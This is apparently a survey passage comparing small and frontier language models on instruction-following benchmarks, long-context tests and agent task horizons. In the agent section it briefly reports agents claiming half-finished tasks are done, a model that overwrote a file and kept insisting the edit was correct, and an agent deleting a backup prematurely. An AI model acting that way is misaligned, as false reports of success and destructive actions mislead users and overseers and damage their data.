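IFEval, the best-known test of instruction following, has about 500 prompts with one to three instructions each. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the instructions come in 25 types that a program can check, such as writing a set number of paragraphs or using a particular word three times. IFBench is also checked automatically, but it uses new instruction types to catch models that have only learned the ones in IFEval. MultiChallenge tests a model's next reply in a conversation with several turns, where the right reply may depend on an instruction or a fact from much earlier. In IFScale, the model must write a business report that includes as many as 500 specified words.

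Alibaba's Qwen team reports the first three for its two small models and several larger open ones:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 64.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.2 | 65.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 88.9 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 88.9 | 61.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 69.0 | 45.3 |

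On IFEval, all six models are within 3.3 points of one another. On IFBench, the range is 17.5 points, and Qwen3.5-4B is almost 10 points behind GPT-OSS-120B, despite being slightly ahead of it on IFEval. IFEval has largely stopped distinguishing between models. Liquid AI reports an IFEval score of 96.66 for LFM3-1.7B, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores. The table probably understates how far Qwen3.5-4B trails the frontier on IFBench, because it includes no closed frontier model and GPT-OSS-120B is itself well short of the frontier.

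The models rank differently on MultiChallenge, where Qwen3.5-4B scores 3.7 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B. Obeying unfamiliar instructions and keeping track of a conversation therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a developer can favour one over the other.

IFEval hides differences between models partly because it combines few instructions. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compared three models with nearly equal IFEval scores, DeepSeek-V3 (86.1), GPT-4o (84.3) and Qwen2.5-72B (84.1). Given ten instructions at once, DeepSeek-V3 followed all ten in 19% of cases, GPT-4o in 21% and Qwen2.5-72B in 2%. On a programming test with six style rules, they followed all six in 1%, 68% and 11% of cases, respectively.

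### The effect of thinking on IFBench

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* reports a much lower IFBench score for Qwen3.5-4B, 33.5 instead of 59.2, in a comparison with the company's own vision model. The likely reason is thinking mode, which Qwen3.5-4B uses by default. According to a note under its table of vision tests, Liquid AI used "non-reasoning mode" everywhere, which presumably includes the text tests in the next table.

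The scores fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it by running the model with and without thinking under otherwise equal settings. On IFEval, the model scores only 3.6 points lower in Liquid AI's tests than in Qwen's, and on BFCL v4, the tool-calling test, it scores 53.6, higher than the 50.3 that Qwen reports. A generally faulty setup would probably have lowered all three scores. Thinking should also help most with unfamiliar constraints such as exact counts, because the model can draft an answer and check the count before giving it.

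Harada and colleagues found a similar effect in other models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, satisfied ten instructions 38% of the time, twice as often as DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high effort. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 planned for each instruction in turn. When a prompt required the letter "m" at least six times, for instance, it listed suitable words before writing.

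Just telling a model to plan does not have the same effect. Vasileva (*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, 2026) asked three strong models to plan before answering and found no consistent gain. Asking models to check and revise a finished answer raised the rate of complete success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

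### Do failures multiply?

Harada and colleagues tested whether a model's chance of following several instructions at once equals the product of its chances of following each one. They used ManyIFEval, which extends IFEval to ten compatible instructions and keeps the writing task the same as instructions are added. For six models, they first multiplied success rates from prompts with a single instruction. The product differed from the measured success rate on ten instructions by an average of 34 percentage points. When they instead multiplied the success rates for each instruction measured alongside the other nine, the average error fell to 2 points.

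The averages for individual models show the same thing. The two predictions below are each model's average success rate per instruction, raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Success with one instruction | Success per instruction among ten | Predicted from one | Predicted from ten | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 11% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 39% | 5% | 4% |
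| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 72% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |

The chance of following every instruction falls as the success rates for each one multiply, but each instruction also gets harder to follow when others accompany it. Small models lose the most. As the number of instructions rises from one to ten, the per-instruction success rate falls by 25 points for Gemma 2 2B, 17 for Gemma 2 9B and only 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models also start with a lower success rate, and both disadvantages compound when a model has to follow every instruction.

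Vasileva tested more directly whether failures are independent, using 36 types of constraint, up to 12 at a time, and 15 mostly recent models. For each pair of constraints, she calculated a correlation that is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. The mean was 0.067. In the abstract of the version listed for the ICML conference, which used somewhat different models and constraints, the mean is 0.017. The few strong correlations were mechanical, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

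Pooling strong and weak models can make the results appear to contradict this. With eight constraints, the average model follows each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, far above the 0.08% given by raising 0.41 to the eighth power. GPT-5.5 often follows all eight and most of the others hardly ever do, so the average of their success rates is far higher than the success rate of an average model. Constraints that differ in difficulty complicate the calculation further. The correlations avoid the pooling problem because Vasileva calculated them separately for each model.

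Even strong models can reliably meet only a few constraints at once on this test. GPT-5.5 meets all of them less than half the time once there are seven, Claude Opus 4.7 once there are six, and the other 13 models by four at the latest. Adding constraints most hurts performance on those the model must track while writing, such as word counts. Models can usually still include a required word or produce a table. Many failures are also near misses. For example, a response with 48 words instead of 50 fails but earns 0.96 on Vasileva's partial-credit score.

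Retrying a prompt helps less than it would if the tries were independent. When Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt, the best gain in complete success was 22 to 24 points, less than half of the 51 to 54 points she would expect from independent tries. Within one answer, a model's failures on different constraints may be almost independent, but across tries the model tends to fail on the same prompts.

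In Eliav's essay experiment, which used much longer lists of rules, reliability also fell, even for a strong model. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

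Sonnet 5's perfect-response rate of 94% at ten rules implies about 99.4% reliability per rule. At that reliability, it would write a perfect essay 77% of the time at 40 rules, but it does so only 24% of the time. The gap is striking because the added rules are mostly easy ones about including or avoiding a word, though some of it may come from the difficulty of fitting dozens of required words into a short essay. Qwen 27B, which ran without thinking, is already less reliable at ten rules, but its reliability per rule stays nearly constant up to 40. Its result at ten rules predicts a 12% perfect-response rate at 40, and it gets 9%.

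The gap varies with difficulty, as it does for Li's tiers of facts. Sonnet 5 leads Qwen 27B by 35 points with 10 rules and by 14 with 40, and the two tie with 80.

### Hundreds of instructions

IFScale goes further, but with the simplest possible instruction. Each one requires an exact word, and the score is the share of words that appear in the report, not the share of perfect reports. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, ran 20 models with 10 to 500 required words and found three patterns:

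- The best reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined roughly in a straight line.
- Weaker models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, fell steeply at first and levelled off at 7 to 15%.

When asked to include 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but the steep early fall is not limited to models with few parameters. GPT-4o behaved much like GPT-4.1 nano, and Llama 4 Scout, which also fell early, has over 100 billion parameters. Most of the other models the study counts as small are closed models with unpublished sizes, so the results don't show how well a 4-billion-parameter model would do.

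The types of error also differ. Some models mostly leave out required words, while others use variants, such as "accountable" for "accountability". At 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every variant. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini more often used a variant, but their efforts to comply also made their reports less coherent. At 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Most models also favour words early in the list. This bias peaks at 150 to 200 required words and fades once the model is failing throughout the list.

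Frontier models have since moved far beyond this range. In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test, and several new models included all 500 words (Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). When the test used a larger vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words. GPT-5.5 kept 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip.

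Yet GPT-5.5 obeys seven of Vasileva's constraints less than half the time. The two results are compatible. An accuracy of 99% on 5,000 words still leaves about 50 missing, so the report would fail if every word had to be included. Adding a word also affects only one place in the text, while controlling sentence length or a running total constrains all of it. A claim that a model can follow 5,000 instructions is true only of instructions as simple as including a word.

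### What reinforcement learning has changed

Checkable constraints suit reinforcement learning well, because a program can score every attempt cheaply and without a human judge. Liquid AI used pure reinforcement learning to make LFM2-2.6B-Exp from its existing LFM2-2.6B, without adding parameters. Smith, on the news site Aigazine, gives the company's scores before and after:

| Test | Before | After | Reduction in errors |
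|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.25 | 88.13 | 37% |
| Multi-IF | 60.46 | 73.05 | 32% |
| IFBench | 24.73 | 44.40 | 26% |

These are the developer's figures, reported second-hand, and no independent test supports them. If they are right, most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar constraints, since errors fell proportionally about two thirds as much on IFBench as on IFEval. That would suggest a general skill if Liquid AI's training avoided the constraint types in IFBench, but whether it did is unclear from Smith's account.

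According to Liquid AI, the IFBench score is also higher than that of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model 263 times larger. This shows that a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of parameters to score 44 on IFBench, though it doesn't make the small model comparable overall.

Keeping such a gain in a general-purpose model may be harder. LFM2.5-VL-3B, Liquid AI's August 2026 vision model, is built on a newer language model of the same size, and its training also included reinforcement learning with several rewards, but it scores only 25.8 on IFBench. As with the uneven scores of LFM3-1.7B, the cause could be competition between skills or less training on instruction following. The evaluation settings may also differ.

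### Losing instructions over a conversation

Users often give instructions over several messages, and the model has to keep following the earlier ones. Harada and colleagues adapted their test so that each turn added an instruction, and performance fell as the instructions accumulated, much as it had when they were all in a single prompt.

In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a simulated user reveals a task bit by bit. The 15 models they tested scored 39% lower on average across six tasks than when they got the whole task in one message. Most of the loss came from inconsistency, as models made early guesses about what the user wanted and then relied on them even when later messages conflicted with those guesses. Small and large models suffered similar proportional losses, so increasing size alone does not seem to fix this weakness.

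Larger models do score higher on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to several turns and languages. In Liquid AI's table, Qwen3.5-2B scores 53.5 and Qwen3.5-4B 66.7, while Gemma 4 E2B scores 69.4 and E4B 77.4. But E2B also beats Qwen3.5-4B, which has about the same number of stored parameters, so differences between developers are as large here as the difference from doubling the size. Some of the larger models' advantage may come from better command of languages other than English, since Multi-IF tests multiple languages and multiple turns together.

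### Recipe or size

Larger models in the same family usually follow instructions better, but how much better depends heavily on the test. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-4B makes 48% fewer errors than Qwen3.5-2B on IFEval but only 6% fewer on IFBench. Gemma 4 E4B makes 29% and 8% fewer than E2B. Turning thinking on apparently removes 39% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on IFBench, and reinforcement learning removed 26% of LFM2-2.6B's. Thinking and reinforcement learning therefore both seem to help far more with unfamiliar constraints like IFBench's than doubling the number of parameters does.

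Newer training has also outweighed larger differences in size. Qwen3.5-4B beats the previous generation's 30-billion-parameter thinking model by 7.7 points on IFBench and 2.5 on MultiChallenge. In Harada and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B satisfied ten instructions no more often than Llama 3.1 8B did. In Vasileva's study, Llama 3.1 70B obeyed every constraint in 11.6% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly six times larger, did so in 12.4%, while GPT-5.5 reached 64.2%. GPT-5.5's unpublished size may account for some of its lead, but size alone is a poor explanation when the two Llama scores differ so little.

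Among small models, parameters seem to matter more. Gemma 2 9B satisfied five writing instructions 37% of the time and Gemma 2 2B only 8%. But the smaller model did better on the programming test with style rules, succeeding 36% of the time with four rules, compared with 10% for the larger one. Harada and colleagues attribute much of the open models' trouble to a single rule, which requires an indentation of exactly two spaces. Python programmers normally use four, so the models were probably following a habit from their training data. Because an answer must follow every rule to succeed, one such habit can cause a failure, and adding parameters doesn't remove it.

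The better-supported sign of a size limit is that reliability drops as instructions accumulate, most steeply for the smallest model. But this evidence comes from 2024 models that ran without thinking. A stronger test would train a current 2-billion-parameter model and a larger model from the same family on the same constraints, then check whether the smaller model's reliability still drops faster as new types of constraint are added. The existing results give little reason to expect a hard limit at a few billion parameters, because every intervention that makes a model more reliable on individual instructions also increases the number it can follow at once.

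## Advertised and usable context length

A model's advertised context length is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, counting both the input and the text it generates. Qwen lists 262,144 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, or around 200,000 English words. The model can run on a text that long but won't necessarily find a particular sentence in it or draw the right conclusion from it.

Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still scores above some threshold. It depends on the test and the threshold, and the choice of threshold matters most for small models.

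### Two thresholds

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 13 tasks of adjustable length. In some, the model finds facts inserted into irrelevant text. In others, it follows chains of variable assignments, picks out the most frequent words or answers questions about one document among many. Each model gets 500 examples of each task at each length tested, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest at which its average score beats 85.6%, Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens.

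*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) sets each model's threshold at 85% of its own score on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens. Its questions share hardly any words with the passages that answer them. For example, the question might be who has been to Egypt, when the only relevant sentence is about someone who lives next to the pyramids of Giza.

Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128,000 tokens, but its effective length is 32,000 on RULER and 1,000 on NoLiMa. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from NoLiMa's harder questions, but their different thresholds for effective length also contribute. The last column below applies NoLiMa's rule to RULER's scores, with 4,000 tokens as the short input.

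| Model | Score at 4,000 tokens | At 64,000 | At 128,000 | Effective length, fixed threshold | Effective length, relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| GLM4 9B | 94.7 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64,000 | at least 128,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 68.1 | 65.0 | below 4,000 | 16,000 |

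A fixed threshold can make a model that is weak at every length appear to have a context problem. LWM 7B fails even at 4,000 tokens, although its score drops only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, compared with 30 for Llama 3.1 70B. A relative threshold hides this weakness. It gives LWM an effective length of 16,000 tokens, even though the model's score at that length, 73.7, is lower than Llama 3.1 8B's at 128,000. Someone choosing a model for long documents needs the absolute score, while the relative score is better for finding out whether length itself is the problem.

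On NoLiMa, a fixed threshold of 85.6% would leave many small models with no effective length. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores only 76.7% on the short inputs.

### Why long inputs are difficult

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The token being processed has a list of numbers called a query, each earlier token has a list called a key, and the model scores each pair by taking the dot product of the two lists. This score alone carries no information about where the tokens are. Most current models add that information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which groups the numbers in queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position m, pair i (counting from 0) turns by

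m · b^(−2i/d)

radians, where d is how many numbers the model rotates and b is a constant called the base. Position then affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. The first pairs turn quickly and help distinguish neighbouring tokens. The last ones turn slowly and help distinguish distant ones.

The slow pairs cause trouble on long inputs because they reach angles that never occurred in training. Llama 2 has b = 10,000 and d = 128, so its slowest pair turns by about 27 degrees over the 4,096 tokens of a training text. At 32,768 tokens it would turn by about 217 degrees.

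Developers can raise the base, which slows the rotation, and then train the model further on long texts. Qwen3.5-4B has a base of 10 million. YaRN, a method from 2023, needs much less additional training or none. It slows the slow pairs by a chosen factor, leaves the fast ones unchanged and partly slows those in between. With a factor of 4, Qwen3.5-4B accepts 1,010,000 tokens, because its slow pairs now take a million tokens to rotate as far as they used to in a quarter of a million. However, this makes distant positions harder to tell apart. Common software also applies the same factor to every input, which Qwen warns can make the model worse on short texts.

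Longer inputs also spread attention over more tokens. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a relevant token's score is higher than that of n irrelevant tokens by Δ, its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

With a lead of 6.9, the relevant token gets half the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but less than 1% among 128,000. A shared word probably produces a larger lead than an association such as that between Egypt and Giza, which would explain why scores on NoLiMa fall so early. Modarressi and colleagues also attribute the decline to attention, which works less well in long texts when no words match. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs reduce performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly.

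A third difficulty is that models get few long examples to learn from. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes the training of one 9-billion-parameter model in unusual detail. The MiniCPM team started from a model trained on 7 trillion tokens and continued pre-training for another 1.5 trillion. Of these 8.5 trillion tokens, only 113.5 billion (1.3%) came in sequences of 160,000 or 520,000 tokens. The model processed fewer than 100,000 sequences at the 520,000-token length, compared with about 250 million in the main stage at 4,000 tokens.

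Even long texts mostly train a model on short-range connections, because the next word usually depends on the last few sentences. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) tests giving more weight to predictions that have a long stretch of relevant text before them. Code can also provide long-range connections, since a function may depend on a definition in another file. *OctoLong* (2026) reports that training on code from several repositories together improves how models handle long contexts.

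### Memory and compressed layers

For each earlier token, the model stores its key and its value, which is the set of numbers that attention passes on when it selects that token. This key-value cache grows with the input.

Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, but only eight use full attention and need such a cache. Each of the eight has four sets of keys and values, called heads, with 256 numbers per key and 256 per value. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

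2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 32,768 bytes = 32 KiB

and 262,144 tokens take up 8 GiB. The model's 4.7 billion parameters need about 8.8 GiB at the same precision, so a full context almost doubles the memory requirement. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each shrinks them to 2.2 GiB, and then the cache is more than three times as large as the model. On a phone or an ordinary laptop, memory may therefore run out long before the advertised limit.

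With full attention in all 32 layers, the cache for the longest input, 262,144 tokens, would be 32 GiB. But 24 of the layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new one. Going by the dimensions Qwen lists, the summaries in those 24 layers total about 12.6 million numbers, or 24 MiB at 2 bytes each, regardless of input length. Full attention in the same layers would need 24 GiB for the longest input, about a thousand times as much.

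Compression on this scale has to lose detail, and models that rely on it entirely have done badly. Hsieh and colleagues tested two such models, Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-v5. Both were far behind Llama 2 7B at lengths up to 4,000 tokens and got much worse at 8,000. A hybrid model keeps some attention layers so that it can look up exact details.

MiniCPM-SALA is also a hybrid, with linear attention in three quarters of its layers. The rest use sparse attention, in which the model attends only to a small, selected part of the text. This saves computation but not memory, since the model must still store keys and values for the whole text. It might also dilute attention less, because fewer irrelevant tokens receive weight. The MiniCPM team removed RoPE from these sparse layers to help recall over long distances.

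Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 alternates layers that attend only to nearby text with layers that attend to the whole input. The whole-input layers use the same numbers as both keys and values, which should halve the cache they need.

### From finding a fact to reasoning over documents

The easiest long-context test is the needle in a haystack, in which a model must find a single fact inserted into a long, irrelevant text. Small models can pass it perfectly. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a predecessor of MiniCPM-SALA that was trained on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens but still found the fact every time in texts four times that long, while attending to only about 6,000 tokens at once.

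RULER is harder because many of its tasks involve several facts or similar-looking distractors. ASCII.jp reports RULER scores at 128,000 tokens of 65.6 for LFM3-1.7B and 87.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. In Hsieh and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 scored 81.2 at that length and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4. If the two sets of results are comparable, Qwen3.5-9B, which runs on a laptop, has reached the level of the frontier models of two years earlier. RULER leaves little room to measure how much better today's frontier models are.

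Models in the 2024 tests also made errors other than missing a fact. When Hsieh and colleagues asked Yi-34B for the most common words in a list of 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt. Mistral 7B sometimes answered "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the most common words in the list.

In MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, the model must tell apart answers to nearly identical requests, such as eight poems on the same subject, and reproduce a particular one, say the fifth. It has to keep track of their order because matching words would turn up all eight.

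A model that found the passages but chose among them at random would be right 50% of the time with two passages, 25% with four and 12.5% with eight. In the MiniCPM team's tests at 128,000 tokens, Ministral-3-R, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, scored 50.3%, 22.7% and 14.5%. These scores look very much like guessing, though partial credit for similar text makes the comparison rough. The other models in the team's table scored below 30% with two passages, so they often failed to reproduce either one.

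| Model | Parameters | RULER | MRCR, two passages | MRCR, eight passages | NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-SALA | 9 billion | 89.4 | 28.6 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 71.7 | 26.5 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-v2 | 9 billion | 68.0 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Ministral-3-R | 8 billion | 45.1 | 50.3 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| Falcon-H1R | 7 billion | 36.3 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

All scores in the table are for 128,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, the best of these models answers fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, while the June 2025 update of *NoLiMa* reports 64.7% for GPT-4.1 at the same length. A small model's score can start to fall at much shorter lengths. Gemma 3 4B scores 73.6% on short inputs, 16.4% at 4,000 tokens and 0.9% at 32,000.

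The questions in AA-LCR are closer to office work. Artificial Analysis (2025) had students write 100 questions about sets of company reports, legal texts and other real documents. The sets average about 100,000 tokens each. Each answer requires combining information from several documents, for example to compare financial figures across company reports. Human testers typically got 40 to 60% right on the first attempt. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, got 69%.

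Small models do better here than one might expect from their NoLiMa scores. Qwen reports 57.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and 63.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 50.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. One reason may be that real documents often repeat words from the question, such as a company's name or a year. The two Qwen models also reason before answering by default, so they can collect the relevant facts before combining them.

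Frontier models have improved since o3. Kimi K3 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3%. Kimi K3's score is about 26 points above Qwen3.5-9B's and 32 above Qwen3.5-4B's, although the small models' scores come from their developer and may be for the earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis measured 98.9% accuracy for GPT-6.2 Sol on a related test with medical records.

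LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code. Qwen3.5-4B scores 50.0% and Qwen3.5-9B 55.2%, again ahead of GPT-OSS-120B at 48.2%. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Correcting for guessing lowers the two small models' scores to about 33% and 40%.

### Long-context training or size

The five models in the table above all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, but their RULER scores range from 36 to 89, so parameter count can't be the main reason for many of the low scores. Hybrid architecture doesn't explain the differences either, since MiniCPM-SALA, Nemotron-Nano-v2 and Falcon-H1R are all hybrids and come first, third and last. Differences in training, especially on long texts, are a more likely explanation. However, the MiniCPM team both built the top-scoring model and chose the tests.

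Scores at a given model size have also risen, at least for the best models. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scores 14.2%, while MiniCPM-SALA, from 2026, scores 54.5%. Llama 3.1 405B scores 38.0%, so the newer recipe more than made up for a 45-fold difference in parameters. Ministral-3-R scores only 3.8% on the same test, so progress hasn't been uniform. Different teams ran these tests, perhaps with different thinking settings.

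Controlled comparisons provide better evidence because they change only one part of the training. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* compares two ways of training seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the starting point, data and number of tokens the same. Giving more weight to long-range predictions improved results mainly where the relevant passage was far from the question, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some of a small model's long-context ability undeveloped.

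Changing how a model handles position can also help. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts the position encoding to suit each question. On NoLiMa, this raised Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Qwen3-4B improved less at the same lengths, from 30.6% to 38.0% and from 4.0% to 8.3%. The larger model therefore had considerable ability that its standard position encoding kept it from using, but the smaller one still got more than 90% of questions wrong at 32,000 tokens.

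Usable context also depends on model size. Hsieh and colleagues compared Yi models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters that had the same training length and data mix. The 34-billion model scored much higher than the 6-billion model at 4,000 tokens and lost a smaller share of its score as inputs grew. In the Gemma 3 family, NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens are 16% for the 4-billion model, 40% for the 12-billion and 48% for the 27-billion. Gemma 4's MRCR scores also rise steeply with size.

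The benefit is less dependable among larger models. Llama 3.1 405B scores slightly lower than Llama 3.1 70B on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B scores ten points lower than Llama 3.1 8B on RULER at 128,000. LLM Stats' *AA-LCR* lists Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 68.7%, only 11.7 points above Qwen3.5-4B, though it has about 84 times as many parameters. It is also 20 points below Kimi K3, so much of the gap between Qwen3.5-4B and the frontier remains even for a very large model of the same generation. Kimi K3's still larger size may explain some of its lead, but a newer recipe probably explains more.

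Step-by-step reasoning seems to help less as inputs get longer. On the ten hardest NoLiMa items, asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its score from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000. A model can't reason about the relevant passage if its attention doesn't pick it out.

The evidence suggests that small models trail frontier models at finding individual facts in long contexts because of how they are trained. On tasks that involve many similar passages or indirect associations, training and model size both seem to contribute to the gap. Nobody has yet shown a few-billion-parameter model doing these harder tasks reliably at 128,000 tokens, but long-context training methods are improving too quickly to treat current scores as a limit.

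A model may also be able to avoid long inputs. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to read a document in pieces and to call copies of itself with prompts it writes. No copy processed more than 8,000 tokens at once. On documents of more than 40,000 tokens in OOLONG-synth, a long-context test, the system did as well as GPT-5.4 with a million-token context. The model uses only 3 billion parameters per token but has 35 billion in total, so it is unclear whether a 4-billion-parameter model could learn to divide up the work as well. If it could, a short effective context would matter much less for reading documents, and perhaps also for agents whose own histories fill up the context.

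## Long tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools, over many turns. In each turn, it reads the current state of the task, decides what to do next and writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on turns. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to collect homework from a mailbox, run each student's program and enter a grade in the course software. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest file counts.

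Small models can fail at any point in this loop. The simplest failure is a malformed call, which the harness can't run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that smaller models broke the required answer format more often than larger ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote out a whole sum instead of just the result. A harness can prevent most of these errors by restricting the model to tokens that keep the format valid, but the model can still choose the wrong call.

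Other failures have more to do with losing track of the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures in more than 3,100 agent runs into seven types. In one example, an agent overlooks a permission error and continues as if the command had worked. In another, an agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data. As tasks got longer, planning mistakes and forgotten information came to dominate. All these agents ran on GPT-5 or Claude models, so such failures are not limited to small models.

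Agents can also declare a half-finished job done, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) mention in *The Horizon Gap*. One user commenting on Liquid AI's announcement of LFM2.5-2.6B describes how the model overwrote a whole file instead of editing it, then kept reporting that the edit was correct even after rereading the file. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a wrong action, a failure to recover and a premature claim of success can occur together.

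Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and report that the harness often limits an agent more than the model does, though how much each contributes is still an open question. A low score on a long task may therefore reflect a poor harness as well as too few parameters or a weak training recipe.

### The task horizon

A model's task horizon is the number of steps it can complete at a required success rate s. As with any job of many parts, the chance of completing H steps is p^H if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. Setting this equal to s gives

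H = ln s / ln p

| Reliability per step | Horizon at 50% success | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 4 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 | 513 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step test score, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A small model can therefore score almost as well as a frontier model on short tests and still fail far sooner on long tasks. Task length also has to shrink when higher reliability is required: a model that completes 69 steps half the time can complete only about five if it has to succeed 95% of the time.

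Recovery lengthens the horizon. A model that makes a mistake in 5% of steps and can't repair any has a horizon of 14 steps at 50% success. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes before they do harm, only 1% of steps end in a lasting mistake, and the horizon rises to 69 steps. In general, with an error rate e and a share r of errors repaired, the horizon at 50% success is about

H ≈ 0.69 / (e · (1 − r))

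This leaves out the extra turns that repairs take. Learning to recover can still help as much as learning to avoid mistakes.

Correlated errors can make a model complete more or fewer long tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 90% in the other half. Its average reliability is about 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete fewer than 1% of 100-step tasks. It would actually complete 45%, nearly all of them from the easier half. But if one mistake makes the next more likely within the same task, the model has less chance of recovering, and its horizon is shorter than its initial error rate would suggest.

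METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the horizon in time instead of steps. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR mainly tests the strongest models of each date. Its original series began with OpenAI's GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 with a horizon of a few seconds, but GPT-2 does not show what current training can achieve at that size. METR does not appear to have measured a current model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the evidence on small models has to come from step counts and agent tests.

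### Carrying out a given plan

Sinha and colleagues measured how long a model can carry out a plan it is given. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had both the plan (the sequence of words) and all the necessary knowledge (the dictionary), so it could fail only in execution.

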